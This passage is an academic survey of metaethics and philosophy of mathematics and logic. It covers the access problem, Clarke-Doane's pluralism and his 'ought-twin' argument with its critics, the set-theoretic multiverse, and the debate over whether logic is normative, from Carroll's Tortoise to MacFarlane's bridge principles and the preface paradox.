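People can learn that some things are impossible because impossibility best explains why those things never happen. Suppose an ice cream bar offers three toppings, and each customer can take or leave each one, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Somebody who thought that nine customers could choose different combinations would need to explain why they never do. They would also need to explain why three tossed coins never land in a ninth way, and would need further explanations for particles and planets. It is much simpler to conclude that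 a ninth combination is impossible for any three things with two options each. People could then look for general principles that account for many such cases, and correct them when they conflict, much as scientists do.

Berry's explanation resembles Quine's defence of mathematics but avoids some of the objections to it. Quine needed science to keep using mathematics, whereas Berry needs only that reasoning well about what is possible was once useful to our ancestors. Her explanation would still work if Field succeeded in removing numbers from physics. It could also cover parts of set theory that no scientist uses, because the principles people learned from sundaes and coins apply there too.

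On Berry's account, nobody sees a ninth combination because there cannot be one, so the fact about possibility helps explain what people observe. Moral truths do not help explain things in this way. Street's point was that the goodness of looking after children does not help explain why people do it.

Berry's account is weakest on infinite collections. Nobody has learned that infinite collections are possible by coming across one, and principles drawn from small collections might fail for large ones. Berry compares this to drawing conclusions about birds in Canada from knowledge of birds in New Mexico. We could reasonably expect the Canadian birds to breathe oxygen and have hollow bones, but we would know less about them and be less certain. She thinks our knowledge of infinite collections is similarly limited and uncertain, which would explain why the continuum hypothesis and some axioms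 of set theory remain in dispute. But it also means her account only weakly supports much of higher set theory.

A Kantian could try to use the same strategy by arguing that immoral principles are incoherent in some practical sense. Berry thinks this is much less promising, because people like Kant's borrower, who makes a false promise to repay, seem coherent. Another approach is to say that people have a general ability to detect reasons. Evolution might well have made us good at noticing reasons to believe that a predator is near, or at choosing means to our ends, but it would still be mysterious why the same ability should reveal how we ought to treat strangers.

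Berry concludes that a person who accepts mathematical realism but rejects moral realism because of the access problem need not be a hypocrite. She does not claim to have shown that the problem is worse for ethics overall, since someone may find a solution for ethics that has nothing to do with logic.

Berry's *Morality and Mathematics Book Review* notes that Clarke-Doane's book has also come to treat the access problem as possibly a real one for both mathematics and morality. On this view, the best hope of solving it for either subject is to say that people with rival theories would each have been right about something. Clarke-Doane thinks this can work for mathematics but not for moral realism as traditionally understood.

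## If rival mathematical theories are all true, are rival moralities all true?

Geometry shows most clearly how people with rival theories could all be right. In one model of hyperbolic geometry, the space is the inside of a circle, excluding its edge, and the "lines" are the circle's straight chords. Given a chord and a point not on it, many other chords pass through the point without meeting the first one inside the circle. Euclid's parallel postulate allows only one, so it is false of these lines. His other axioms are true of them, provided that we also measure distances and angles in a special way. People who study this model do not contradict Euclid, because their lines and his are different things.

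Physicists can investigate whether the parallel postulate is true of physical space. But in *Objectivity and Evaluation*, Clarke-Doane calls the corresponding question in pure mathematics misconceived. Someone who kept asking whether lines are *really* Euclidean would at most learn which structure people usually mean by "line". Mathematicians avoid the question by saying which kind of line they mean.

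### Universes of sets

Mathematical pluralists think that much of the rest of mathematics is like geometry. Set theory is the hardest case because mathematicians can define nearly everything, including numbers and spaces, as sets, and so often treat set theory as the final authority. One example is whether every vector space has a basis, which is a set of vectors from which we can build every other vector in exactly one way, as we can reach any point on a map by going some distance east and some distance north. Given the other standard axioms, every vector space has a basis only if the axiom of choice is true. Clarke-Doane explains in *Realism, Objectivity and Evaluation* that for a pluralist the answer is yes in some universes of sets and no in others, and that "There is no deeper answer."

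Mark Balaguer defended a general view of this kind in 1998, that mathematical objects of every possible kind exist. Pluralists have to say that each consistent theory is true of its own objects, not simply that every consistent theory is true, because, as Eklund (2020) points out in *The Normative Pluriverse*, one consistent theory affirms the continuum hypothesis and another denies it, and they cannot both be true of the same things.

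Hamkins (2011), in *The set-theoretic multiverse*, supports pluralism by describing what set theorists do. Their main tool is forcing, which Paul Cohen invented for his 1963 proof about the continuum hypothesis. A set theorist starts with a universe of sets, then adds a new object and everything that the usual operations can build from the universe and that object. This resembles adding the square root of 2 to the fractions to get a larger system of numbers. The larger universe still satisfies the standard axioms, but the set theorist can choose the new object to make the continuum hypothesis true or to make it false. Hamkins thinks these universes are as real as they seem, and that we already know the answer to the continuum hypothesis, which is a detailed account of where it holds and where it fails. If so, no new axiom will settle it the way Hugh Woodin hopes.

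Someone who believes in a single universe of sets will say that nothing exists outside it to add. Hamkins compares this to insisting that −1 has no square root, which is true of the real numbers but not of the complex numbers. Hamkins acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. We can represent every complex number as a pair of real numbers, so anyone who accepts the reals has no good reason to reject the complex numbers. But there is provably no equally complete way to represent a larger universe of sets inside a smaller one, so a person can accept the smaller universe and still regard the larger one as a useful fiction.

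Set theory may also be less like geometry than pluralists suppose. *Hierarchical Multiverse of Sets* (2023) suggests that the line between Euclidean and non-Euclidean geometry is firmer than the line between different set theories, since we can picture different kinds of space but not sets that satisfy the continuum hypothesis and sets that do not. This may only mean that people have no particular sets in mind when they ask about the continuum hypothesis, which would suit the pluralist. Franklin argues instead that the bare parallel postulate is incomplete, rather than true in one place and false in another. It is like "The plane has a finite number of points", which is true of a certain plane with seven points and false of Euclid's. Set theorists, by contrast, intend to talk about *the* sets. But this intention does not guarantee that there is only one universe of sets, or that our use of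 the word "set" would pick out one universe from the rest.

### Making the target bigger

Pluralism's main attraction is that it answers the access problem. As the logician JC Beall puts it, "if you're having trouble hitting the target, then just make your target bigger". If there is only one universe of sets, we could easily have had false beliefs about it. Clarke-Doane quotes Hamkins's example of the principle that a smaller set always has fewer subsets than a larger one. This is true of finite sets, but the standard axioms do not settle whether it holds for infinite ones, and mathematicians could easily have come to regard it as obvious. In *How the continuum hypothesis could have been a fundamental axiom*, Hamkins (2024) argues that if mathematicians had made certain discoveries in a slightly different order, they would have thought the continuum hypothesis indispensable even to calculus.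 According to pluralists, we would not have been wrong in either case, because we would have been describing a different universe.

This solution requires a claim about meaning as well as many universes. If people who reject the axiom of choice mean the same thing by "set" as its supporters, one side is wrong, however many universes there are. Pluralists therefore say the two sides are talking about different things, which we might call sets and "shmets".

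Clarke-Doane does not extend pluralism to arithmetic. The nineteenth-century mathematician Leopold Kronecker is supposed to have said that God made the integers and all else is the work of man. In Clarke-Doane's version, God made one system of integers but "myriad variations on other structures". His reason again involves the strange theory that includes "Arithmetic is inconsistent". Pluralism is roughly the view that every consistent theory is true of something. Someone who thought that the strange theory and ordinary arithmetic were equally good accounts of what is consistent would have no single answer to which theories are consistent, so it would no longer be clear what pluralism means. The access problem itself is about whether our theories could easily have been false, and we cannot make sense of that without facts about what counts as a theory.

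So pluralism reduces the access problem without removing it. Pluralists still need to explain how we know which theories are consistent, as Berry tried to do with her ice cream toppings example. They also have to accept some odd consequences for physics. Some set theories guarantee that any collection of regions of spacetime has a common part, even if it is empty, while weaker ones do not. If neither kind of theory is the correct one, then whether a certain region exists depends on the set theory we use, much as relativity makes whether two distant events happened at the same moment depend on the frame of reference.

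### Ought and ought-twin

In *Objectivity in Ethics and Mathematics* (2015) and later work, Clarke-Doane asks what would happen if ethics were like this too. Suppose that every consistent ethical theory is true of its own properties, so that besides goodness and obligation there are "shgoodness" and "shobligation". In one respect this is easier to believe than the same view of mathematics. Set theorists who add universes add controversial objects, but everyone agrees that there are people and actions, and few would deny that some actions have the property of producing the most happiness. Those who reject utilitarianism deny only that this property is rightness.

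Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons had used a similar idea in the early 1990s against some forms of moral realism, which hold that "good" refers to whatever natural property causes people to use the word as they do. Suppose that on Earth this property fits a consequentialist theory, on which only outcomes matter. On Moral Twin Earth, people also use "good" to praise one another and to decide what to do, but the property that causes this use fits a theory on which some acts are wrong even if they have the best outcome. When an Earthling says that killing one person to save five is good and a Twin Earthling says that it isn't, these forms of realism imply that the two are talking about different properties and do not disagree. Horgan and Timmons think the two obviously disagree, and conclude that this account of "good" must be wrong.

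Clarke-Doane asks what a traveller should conclude who has visited both planets and knows everything about both properties. Let "ought" stand for the Earth property and "ought-twin" for the other. The New Open Question Argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose we know that we ought to kill the one to save the five.
2. There is a similar property, ought-twin, and we also know that we ought-twin *not* to kill the one.
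3. Knowing both of these things, we can still wonder whether to kill the one.
4. If knowing that we ought to kill the one were enough to settle what to do, it would still be enough after we learned something further.
5. So knowing that we ought to kill the one does not settle what to do.

The argument applies to any kind of "ought", whether moral, prudential or all things considered, because the same steps work for each. Asking which property is the *real* ought doesn't help, because it is trivial that we ought to do what we ought to do. A perfect expert on language could tell us which property our word "ought" refers to, but a fact about English is no reason to kill a person or let five die.

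One could say instead that one of the properties is metaphysically special, in the way that being an electron is more basic than being either an electron or a teapot. An example from Eklund makes this look irrelevant. Suppose two communities use "tasty" for different foods, and one community's favourites all happen to contain a certain chemical element. That community's word would pick out a more basic property, but we would not infer that its members had better taste.

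Clarke-Doane's argument extends G. E. Moore's 1903 argument. Moore argued that someone can know that an act would produce the most pleasure, or has any other descriptive property, and still wonder whether it is good. Clarke-Doane adds that someone can know that an act is good and still wonder whether to do it. His argument also goes further than Horgan and Timmons's, which depends on what people mean by moral words and is aimed at theories that identify goodness with a natural property. Clarke-Doane's would apply even if both planets used "ought" for the same property, and even if moral properties were not natural.

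### One question, one deed

Two geometers who disagree about the parallel postulate can agree to study different kinds of line. The traveller can't resolve the question in this way, by saying that we ought to kill the one and ought-twin not to, because that person will either be killed or not. Clarke-Doane concludes that practical questions, which are questions about what to do, are objective in a way that questions about sets are not, since each must have a single answer. But facts do not settle that answer, because ought facts and ought-twin facts would settle it differently. We answer a practical question by forming an intention, and nobody can fully intend both to do something and not to do it.

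On this view, neither realism nor objectivity implies the other. Facts about sets may be independent of us, but there are so many that questions about sets have no single answer. Practical questions do have single answers, because they are not about facts. Clarke-Doane even says that the two are "in tension", since the more facts there are, the less they can settle which rival answer is right.

If this is right, mathematics could support ethical truths, but not ones that settle what to do, which is what most people want from them. Even if we could establish that we ought to help strangers as securely as we can establish a theorem of geometry, it would still be up to us whether to follow this "ought" or another. The access problem would also return in a new form. If we had grown up with ought-twin, our beliefs about what we ought-twin to do might all have been true, but from our present point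 of view we would have done the wrong things.

Ramon Das objects that the contrast with mathematics is unfair. Knowing all the facts about sets and shmets does not settle which to use, just as knowing all the facts about oughts does not settle what to do. Clarke-Doane accepts this but replies that nobody expects mathematics to decide such things, whereas we want to know what we ought to do so that we can act, not to collect "normative theorems". This reply makes the argument depend on a particular view of what ethics is for, and some of the objections below are to that view.

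### Is the question really open?

Sarah McGrath argued in a 2025 paper that some facts clearly do settle a question of this kind, since facts about what will happen settle what to expect. Someone who knows it will rain tomorrow does not have to work out whether to expect rain. Clarke-Doane replies that "It will rain" does not imply that anyone ought to expect rain, so it is unclear why that fact should settle what to expect.

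This seems to miss McGrath's point, which does not require an "ought". Someone who knows that it will rain already expects rain, so they have nothing left to settle. But this limits what the example can show, because knowing that you ought to return a lost wallet does not seem to involve returning it, or even having decided to.

Berry thinks that, in a sense, it does. She suggests that people who understand the word "ought" cannot sincerely accept that they ought to do something without intending to do it, unless they are weak-willed or conflicted. Suppose you conclude that you ought to return the wallet, and then learn that by the standards of some alien community you ought-twin to keep it. If this makes you hesitate, you are reconsidering whether you ought to return it, not asking a further question about whether to do what you ought. If Berry is right, the third step of the argument fails,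 because a person who still wonders whether to kill the one has not fully accepted that they ought to.

Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, answers a similar proposal, on which knowing what one ought to do just *is* settling what to do. If "settling" names a factual relation between knowledge and decisions, there is also a "settling-twin" relation, and we can wonder which of the two to care about. If it doesn't, then something other than knowledge, such as an intention, closes the question. Berry avoids the first problem by appealing directly to intentions, but this brings her close to Clarke-Doane's conclusion. If accepting an "ought" requires an intention, it takes more than believing a fact, and the intention is what settles the matter. This does little to help realists who want the facts alone to settle what to do.

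McGrath's second objection is that "ought" may have no rivals. Some philosophers think this is true of consciousness, since they can make sense of being conscious but not of some slightly different property that would do just as well. If "ought" is also unique, there is no ought-twin and the second step is false. Clarke-Doane answers that we could still wonder whether to consult the facts about what we ought to do. On his model of deliberation, a person who sees a drowning child can decide to "help the child!" without relying on any such facts, even if helping were somehow not good.

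McGrath is willing to accept this model. Perhaps people decide by weighing ordinary facts, and ethical theories explain why certain things are the things to do, as a grammar explains how people talk without telling them how to. Clarke-Doane thinks this would make ethics no more practical than psychology. That is a drawback, but it does not show that McGrath's view is false. Many people would be content with true explanations of why cruelty is wrong, even though someone could know them and be cruel anyway.

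Clarke-Doane (2021), in *From Non-Usability to Non-Factualism*, offers another reason to separate what to do from what we ought to do. Moral sceptics deliberate and make decisions much like everyone else, even while they are unsure of every claim about what anyone ought to do, so their questions must be about something else. This argument is less persuasive than the traveller's dilemma, because people who are unsure can still have a view. People who are unsure whether it will rain still use their best guess when they decide whether to take an umbrella, and sceptics may do the same with "ought".

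### Which rivals matter?

Eklund thinks that moral pluralism raises a serious problem but that Clarke-Doane has described it badly. Rivals to "ought" are sometimes too easy to produce. Suppose you "ought-plus" to do something if you ought to do it and it isn't helping someone across the street on a Thursday. This property exists and differs from what you ought to do, but nobody would hesitate to help someone across the street on a Thursday because of it. So a similar property is not a competitor merely because it exists.

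According to Eklund, a rival matters if some community could have a word for it that plays the same part in their thinking as "ought" plays in ours, because of what the word means and not just because of what they happen to believe. If there are such words, it seems dogmatic to say that we simply care about what we ought to do. Clarke-Doane's more recent definition is similar. He counts ought-twin as a rival because people could use it to praise, blame and guide conduct.

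Eklund does not think the remaining question is easy to state. If we ask which word we *ought* to use, the answer is trivially our own, while the other community will say with equal justification that they ought-twin to use theirs. If we ask without using words like "ought", we seem to be asking about something else, such as which word is more popular. Eklund is challenging realists who feel that there must be a further question and that the world must contain its answer. Clarke-Doane concludes that there *is* such a question and that facts cannot answer it, but Eklund does not.

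Eklund also doubts that practical questions are objective in any interesting sense. Clarke-Doane says that we cannot imagine rival answers to "what to do" because we can do only one thing. But this shows only that a person who decides must decide on something. Someone who picks one of two identical tins of soup also does only one thing, and nobody thinks that tin was the only right choice. It also does not follow that when you and I decide differently in the same circumstances, one of us must be wrong. Berry similarly asks why taking a stand should commit anyone to thinking that their choice specially fits the facts.

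This criticism seems correct. The question about torture is whether only one side of a disagreement can be right. The need to act does not guarantee that, even though there is a sense in which a practical question always has one answer and a question about sets may have several. It would take a further argument to show that people who act differently disagree about something and that at most one of them is right.

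Eklund objects that the tension does not arise only for realists. Someone who thinks that moral judgements are not about facts, but that some are correct whatever anyone thinks, faces the same question about the rivals of those judgements. Clarke-Doane's reply to one of Eklund's examples suggests partial agreement. In the example, a powerful group gives the word "right" its meaning to serve its own interests. There would be facts about what is right in that sense, but we would not think that they should guide us. Clarke-Doane says that if we could not coherently have ended up with any other word, we ought to be grateful that the group's choice happened to answer our practical questions well. Otherwise, the problem is everyone's, not just the realist's.

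### Worth before action

Franklin rejects Clarke-Doane's comparison of higher set theory with individual decisions, and would instead compare arithmetic with judgements of worth. People who are sure that 2 + 2 = 4, or that no one could cross all seven bridges of Königsberg exactly once, are not relying on the axiom of choice. So even if higher set theory has no single truth, core mathematics may have one, and Clarke-Doane himself accepts that there is a single truth about the integers.

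Franklin thinks that ethics is not primarily about what to do. On his view, the moral fact that strikes us most forcefully is that suffering is terrible, whether or not anybody could have prevented it. Killing is wrong because the victim's death is an evil, which is not a fact about action. Franklin admits that there are gaps between "This forest is valuable", "There is a reason not to destroy it" and a decision to leave it alone, but he thinks that each bears on the next. The New Open Question Argument would then concern only the gap between the reason and the decision, and "This forest is valuable" could be a fixed truth.

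Franklin tries to show how such truths could be as firm as those of mathematics with an argument from Archimedes. A 2-kilogram weight sits 1 metre to the left of a pivot, and a 1-kilogram weight sits 2 metres to the right. We want to know whether they balance:

1. Imagine that the weights are made of clay. Spread each one evenly on both sides of the place where it sits, the heavier over 4 metres and the lighter over 2.
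2. The clay now forms an even layer from 3 metres left of the pivot to 3 metres right of it.
3. The two sides are exactly alike, so the beam balances.
4. Spreading the clay did not change its effect on the beam, so the original weights balance too.

We learn something about unequal weights from little more than the equality of two sides. Franklin thinks ethics can proceed in the same way from the equal worth of persons. For example, John Rawls, who wanted "a kind of moral geometry", derived principles of justice by asking what people would agree to if they did not know their place in society. Since they would all be in the same position, none could arrange matters to favour themselves.

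A pluralist will object to the premise of equality at the start of such arguments. Franklin mentions that Peter Singer also reasons strictly from a principle of equality, but one that gives equal weight to equal *interests*, so that an animal's pain counts as much as a similar pain in a human being. Like the axioms of two geometries, the two principles lead to very different conclusions, and Franklin grants that many past societies did without the equality of persons altogether. Moving from actions to worth therefore doesn't exclude rivals, since there could also be a "worth-twin" that belongs to interests. Arithmetic escapes pluralism because we need facts about consistency even to say what a theory is or what follows from it. Franklin would need a comparable reason to think there is only one kind of worth. His comparison with 2 + 2 = 4 shows what a single moral truth would be like if there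 were one, but people can state and compare rival moral theories even if the equality of persons isn't true.

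## Does accepting logic commit one to truths about what to believe?

The five-step argument is meant to show that epistemic truths, among others, are possible, and logic seems to be the most direct way to establish them. Suppose that accepting that a conclusion follows from some premises involved accepting that anyone who believes the premises ought to believe the conclusion. Then everyone who accepts logic would be committed to some epistemic truths, and nobody would need to defend those truths by analogy.

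A short dialogue from 1895, Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, shows why this is not straightforward. The Tortoise takes a piece of Euclid and asks Achilles to write it in his notebook:

(A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other. (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing. (Z) So those two sides are equal to each other.

At first the Tortoise accepts A and B but not C, the claim that if A and B are true, Z must be true. Achilles asks it to accept C, and it does, but it still doesn't accept Z. When Achilles protests that Z follows from A, B and C, the Tortoise has him write that down as D, and accepts D but not Z. Achilles declares that "Logic would take you by the throat", and the Tortoise has him write down a further premise, E. Months later he is still writing, and by the Tortoise's count they have passed a thousand steps.

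Philosophers disagree about the lesson of Carroll's dialogue. Some conclude that nobody can justify any inference, since every justification is one more thing to infer from. Peter Winch thought instead that learning to infer is learning to *do* something, and that no list of further claims can replace doing it. On Winch's reading, adding premises to the notebook never helps because the Tortoise already has all the premises it needs.

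C doesn't settle whether the Tortoise is doing anything wrong, because it is about what must be true if A and B are, and doesn't mention anyone's beliefs. To criticise the Tortoise, Achilles needs something more like "Anyone who accepts A and B ought to accept Z". The Tortoise could agree with that and still not accept Z, just as someone can know what they ought to do and not do it. But if the claim is true, the Tortoise is making a mistake, whether or not Achilles can persuade it. The question is whether someone who accepts that Z follows from A and B must also accept a claim of this kind.

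### Penguins

Gilbert Harman doubted that any simple claim of this kind is true. Steinberger (2017) explains in *Consequence and normative guidance* that Harman thought people confuse two subjects. Logicians study relations among propositions. These relations never change and are not about anyone's mind, whereas a theory of reasoning is about how people should form, keep and give up beliefs. Logical principles, Harman wrote, "are not directly rules of belief revision".

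Suppose you believe that all birds can fly and that penguins are birds. It follows that penguins can fly, but you should give up the belief that all birds can fly rather than conclude that penguins can. Logic shows only that your two beliefs and the claim that penguins cannot fly can't all be true. You have to know something about birds to tell which one to reject.

Harman's challenge is to say what systematic connection there is, if any, between facts about what follows and norms for reasoning.

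### Thirty-six bridges

In 2004 John MacFarlane gave the name "bridge principle" to any principle that would make the connection, and worked out a way of listing the candidates. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic*, the template is roughly this:

If C follows from certain premises, then [some norm about believing the premises and believing C].

Filling in the norm involves three choices:

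- It can be about what you ought to do, what you may do, or what you have a reason to do.
- It can be about believing C or only about not disbelieving C. To disbelieve something is to reject it as false, so a person with no opinion neither believes nor disbelieves it.
- The "ought" can apply to the conclusion alone, to the premises and the conclusion separately, or to the whole combination.

That makes 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 principles. Each has one version that applies whenever C follows and another that applies only when you know that C follows, so there are 36. MacFarlane gave them labels, and three are enough to show how they differ:

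- Co+: if C follows from some premises and you believe them, you ought to believe C.
- Wo+: if C follows from some premises, you ought to make sure that you believe C if you believe them.
- Wo−: if C follows from some premises, you ought not to believe them while disbelieving C.

If you believe the premises, Co+ requires you to believe C, whereas Wo+ requires you either to believe C or to give up a premise.

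Co+ fails because it implies that you ought to believe that penguins can fly. John Broome pointed out that it also implies that you ought to believe whatever you already believe, since every claim follows from itself. If you believed for no reason that the number of stars is even, Co+ would imply that you ought to believe it. Wo+ has neither of these implications.

Harman's next objection concerns clutter. If you are wearing blue socks, it follows that you are wearing blue socks or pigs can fly, and so do infinitely many equally useless claims. Under Wo+, you must either believe all of them or give up your belief about your socks. Under Wo−, you only have to avoid rejecting them.

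Both principles can also demand too much. A surprising theorem may follow from the axioms of arithmetic even though its shortest proof has more steps than there are protons in the visible universe. By Wo+, anyone who believes the axioms ought to believe the theorem or give up an axiom. By Wo−, someone who believes the axioms ought not to reject the theorem, even if they find it incredible and could never discover that it follows. We could avoid this by restricting both principles to consequences that people know about. MacFarlane objected that the less logic people knew, the freer they would then be to believe what they liked, whereas we study logic partly to learn how we should have been reasoning all along.

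Wo− is the mildest of the three and may be too mild. Suppose somebody believes that it is raining and that it is cold, but claims to have no opinion about whether it is both. This person does not violate Wo−, since they have not rejected anything. The Tortoise does not violate Wo− either, since it never says that Z is false. To criticise the Tortoise we need something like Wo+, restricted to consequences that a person recognises and has some reason to consider. Most of the objections so far do not apply to this restricted principle, but the next one does.

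### A book with a hundred claims

An author has written a carefully researched book of 100 claims, each 99% likely to be true, so it seems reasonable to believe each one. If the claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the book probably contains a mistake. With 300 such claims, the chance falls to about 5%. It seems reasonable for the author to admit in the preface that the book contains errors while standing by every claim in it.

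This is the preface paradox, which David Makinson published in 1965. "All the claims in this book are true" obviously follows from the claims taken together, yet the author believes each claim and disbelieves that they are all true, which violates even Wo−.

MacFarlane responds that the author is in a tragic position, and will fail in some obligation whatever she does. Others weaken the "ought" to "has a reason", so that her knowledge that she makes mistakes can outweigh her reason to believe the whole. But this seems too lenient in simple cases. Someone who firmly believes that it is raining and that it is cold, but denies that it is both, is not just giving one reason less weight than another.

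Hartry Field replaces belief with degrees of confidence. His principle is that your doubt about the conclusion of a valid argument should be no greater than your doubts about the premises added together. If you are 99% sure of each of two premises, your doubt about each is 1%, so you should be at least 98% sure of what follows from them. With 100 such premises, the doubts add up to 100%, so the principle sets no minimum confidence in the conclusion, and the author may be only 37% sure of the whole book. No stricter rule would work in general. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket is 99% likely to lose, but the chance that they all lose is zero.

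Field's principle also explains why the two cases seemed to conflict. Doubts hardly add up over two premises, so denying that it is raining and cold looks clearly mistaken. Over a whole book, they can add up until no confidence in the conclusion is left. Steinberger also thinks the number of premises matters.

Field's principle works less well for a mathematics book. Hattiangadi, in *Is Logic Normative?*, imagines an accomplished mathematician whose book contains only necessary truths. If she ought to be certain of each one, she has no doubts to add up, so she ought also to be certain that the book contains no mistakes, even though she has caught herself making mistakes before. That history may be a reason not to be certain of each theorem, but Field's principle requires certainty about every logical truth, however difficult, because it also covers arguments with no premises. No human could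 do this, so the principle makes more sense as a description of an ideal than as advice.

### Ideals, advice and blame

Steinberger (2019), in *Three ways in which logic might be normative*, argues that distinguishing three kinds of norm explains why the debate has made so little progress. Evaluations set a standard for assessing someone's beliefs, directives guide a person who is deciding what to believe, and we use appraisals to praise or blame.

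As an evaluation, Wo− applies to the person who believes the axioms of arithmetic but rejects a theorem with an impossibly long proof, because their beliefs cannot all be true. As a directive it is useless, since they have no way of following it, and nobody would blame them. So the objection that a principle demands too much counts against it as a directive but not as an evaluation. MacFarlane's worry about ignorance applies to evaluations but not to directives, because an ideal should not become less demanding when somebody is ignorant of it, but advice has to start from what people know. Steinberger thinks Harman was asking for directives, while MacFarlane and Hartry Field were offering standards for assessing beliefs from the outside.

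The book's author also looks less paradoxical in this light. Her beliefs fall short of the ideal, because her 100 claims and her belief that at least one of them is mistaken cannot all be true. But it would be bad advice to tell her to give up a claim at random, or to stop admitting that she makes mistakes.

Harman's challenge may be easier to meet with a principle about what does not follow, such as that you ought not to deduce C from premises that don't entail it. Since this principle never requires anyone to believe anything, it cannot require us to clutter our minds with trivial consequences or to believe that penguins fly. A writer can also follow it while saying in her preface that her book contains errors. The principle has to be limited to deduction, because we may infer that the sun will rise tomorrow from its always having risen, even though this doesn't strictly follow. It also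 doesn't explain what is wrong with the Tortoise's reasoning, since the Tortoise's mistake is to draw too few inferences.

### Where the "ought" comes from

Even a satisfactory bridge principle might not be part of logic. Gillian Russell (2020), in *Logic isn't normative*, argues that logic is connected with norms only in a weak sense. Blake-Turner and Russell (2018), in *Logical pluralism without the normativity*, compare logic to physics. According to classical mechanics, force equals mass times acceleration, so if you believe that the force on an object is 24 newtons, you should not believe that its mass times its acceleration is anything else. That doesn't make mechanics a theory about what to believe. The "should" comes from a background norm that people ought to believe only what is true, and Blake-Turner and Russell think the same is true of logic.

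They also present defenders of bridge principles with a dilemma. If a bridge principle followed from facts about validity alone, Hume's law would imply that those facts are normative. But facts about validity depend on non-normative matters, such as which words a language contains and how the truth of a sentence depends on the truth of its parts. If a bridge principle does not follow from those facts alone, then logic, like physics and arithmetic, bears on belief only with the help of a further norm.

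We can see the background norm at work in a derivation by Claire Field and Bruno Jacinto (2022), in *Bridge Principles and Epistemic Norms*. They understand "ought" here as an evaluation, so that something ought to be so if it is so in every situation that is ideal as far as a person's beliefs are concerned. Their proof that Wo− follows from the norm of believing only truths goes roughly like this:

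1. In an ideal situation, everything you believe is true.
2. Suppose that in such a situation you believe A and B, and C follows from them. Then A and B are true, so C is true.
3. If you disbelieved C, you would have a false belief. So you don't disbelieve it.
4. So you ought not to believe A and B while disbelieving C.

Logic contributes only the step from the truth of A and B to the truth of C. Wo+ also follows, but only from a more demanding norm, which anyone worried about clutter has reason to reject.

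Niko Kolodny thinks the background norm concerns evidence instead. Suppose you believe both that your train leaves at nine and that it doesn't, and the timetable says nine. You could remove the contradiction by deciding that it doesn't leave at nine, but that would be a strange way to improve your beliefs. Kolodny thinks the belief that it doesn't leave at nine was already wrong, because it went against the evidence. On this view, there is no separate duty to be consistent. People who respond correctly to their evidence won't have contradictory beliefs, and caring about consistency for its own sake would only be a concern for mental tidiness.

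Neither norm gives much reason to fault the Tortoise, whose beliefs are all true and well supported. Maximilian van Remmen argued in 2026 that the case for giving logic an independent role is strongest here. He accepts that logical standards operate alongside more general epistemic norms when we assess a person's beliefs at a given time, but he thinks logical consequence also guides people through an inquiry in its own right. If you are looking for Ann and know that she is either at the museum or at the concert, and that she is not at the museum, you should conclude that she is at the concert. This is plausible, but it applies to people who want to know where Ann is. The Tortoise has no interest in the triangle, so it is hard to name a rule of inquiry that it breaks.

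On an older view, which scholars often attribute to Kant and Frege, logic needs no help from other norms because nobody can think without being subject to it. A driver who ignores the traffic laws is still driving, but someone who persistently ignores the rules of chess, even after others object, is no longer playing chess. Similarly, someone who never recognised a logical mistake as a mistake would not count as thinking at all. If this is right, the Tortoise has stopped reasoning rather than reasoned badly. But a theory of what counts as thinking is not part of logic, just as a theory of what counts as playing chess is not part of the rules of chess, so people can accept every claim in a logic textbook and still reject this view.

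### Policies instead of facts

Hartry Field connects logic and norms more closely than Russell does, but in a way that gives even less support to epistemic truths. He starts from disagreements about logic. Suppose a mathematician shows that a contradiction follows from the assumption that no number has a certain property. Most mathematicians will conclude that some number has it. Constructive mathematicians will not, unless there is a way to find the number. Field thinks the two sides disagree about whether it is a mistake to accept the premise without accepting the conclusion. If "valid" just meant "valid by the rules I use", both sides would be right and they would have nothing to argue about. On his view, to regard an argument as valid is, in large part, to accept "a constraint on belief".

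On this view, a person who accepts a logic also accepts norms. But Field thinks that norms for belief do not state facts. Some of his reasons are familiar from ethics, including the access problem and Mackie's worry about queerness. He adds that we judge norms by how well they serve our aims in forming beliefs, and these aims compete. Someone who mainly wants to avoid mistakes might prefer a more cautious logic than someone who mainly wants to learn as much as possible. He concludes that there is usually no fact about which norms are best. Field's view of epistemic claims is much like an expressivist's view of ethical ones.

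This also makes logic a slightly weaker example for the five-step argument. If judging an argument valid partly means adopting a policy, the judgement may not simply report a truth. But Field does not *define* validity by the policy, and some logical questions seem factual on any view. For example, whether a machine would ever find a contradiction in arithmetic does not depend on anyone's policy about what to believe.

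Hattiangadi tests the claim that norms are part of the concept of validity. If they were, nobody who understood the concept could accept that an argument is valid and reject the corresponding norm. But competent philosophers often do this. Harman knew that "A or B" follows from A, but denied that people who believe A ought to believe "A or B". The test also counts against Wo+. In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so by Wo+ one way for a person with contradictory beliefs to do what they ought is to believe everything. Each belief they added, however absurd, would then bring them closer to doing what they ought. A logician can sensibly reject that without misunderstanding "valid".

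The test seems to show that no particular norm is part of the meaning of "valid". People who call an argument valid may still usually be endorsing some policy. That weaker claim may be all Field needs, but it doesn't support realism, because policies that depend on people's attitudes are not truths that hold whatever anyone thinks.

### More than one logic

Pluralists about logic hold that more than one logic is correct, and this complicates all of these positions. In the version that JC Beall and Greg Restall defend, an argument is valid if its conclusion is true in every case in which its premises are true, and there are several equally good ways to define a case. If a case must settle every question, we get standard logic. If a case can be a stage in an investigation that leaves some questions open, we get constructive logic. So the argument about the number is valid in one sense and not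 in the other, and the two groups of mathematicians can both be right.

But they still have to decide what to believe. Suppose we combine each logic with its own version of Wo+. By the standard version, a person who accepts the mathematician's premise ought either to accept that there is such a number or to give up the premise. By the constructive version, they may keep the premise without accepting the conclusion. A pluralist can say that these are different kinds of "ought", like the rules of two different games. The difficulty is that people who want true beliefs do not seem to have a free choice of game:

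1. Suppose that A is true, and that B follows from A in a stronger logic but not in a weaker one.
2. Both logics are correct, so neither leads from truth to falsehood.
3. So B is true.
4. So someone who wants to believe truths has a reason to follow the stronger logic.

If this is right, the weaker logic may be correct without affecting what people should believe. The argument is less clear when each logic allows inferences that the other does not.

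Principles about what does *not* follow have the opposite effect. If we ought to avoid every deduction that is invalid according to some correct logic, we may deduce only what the most cautious correct logic allows, and drawing the standard conclusion about the number becomes a mistake. A pluralist who accepted both kinds of principle would therefore have to say that some people ought not to keep a premise without believing a certain conclusion, and also ought not to deduce that conclusion from it.

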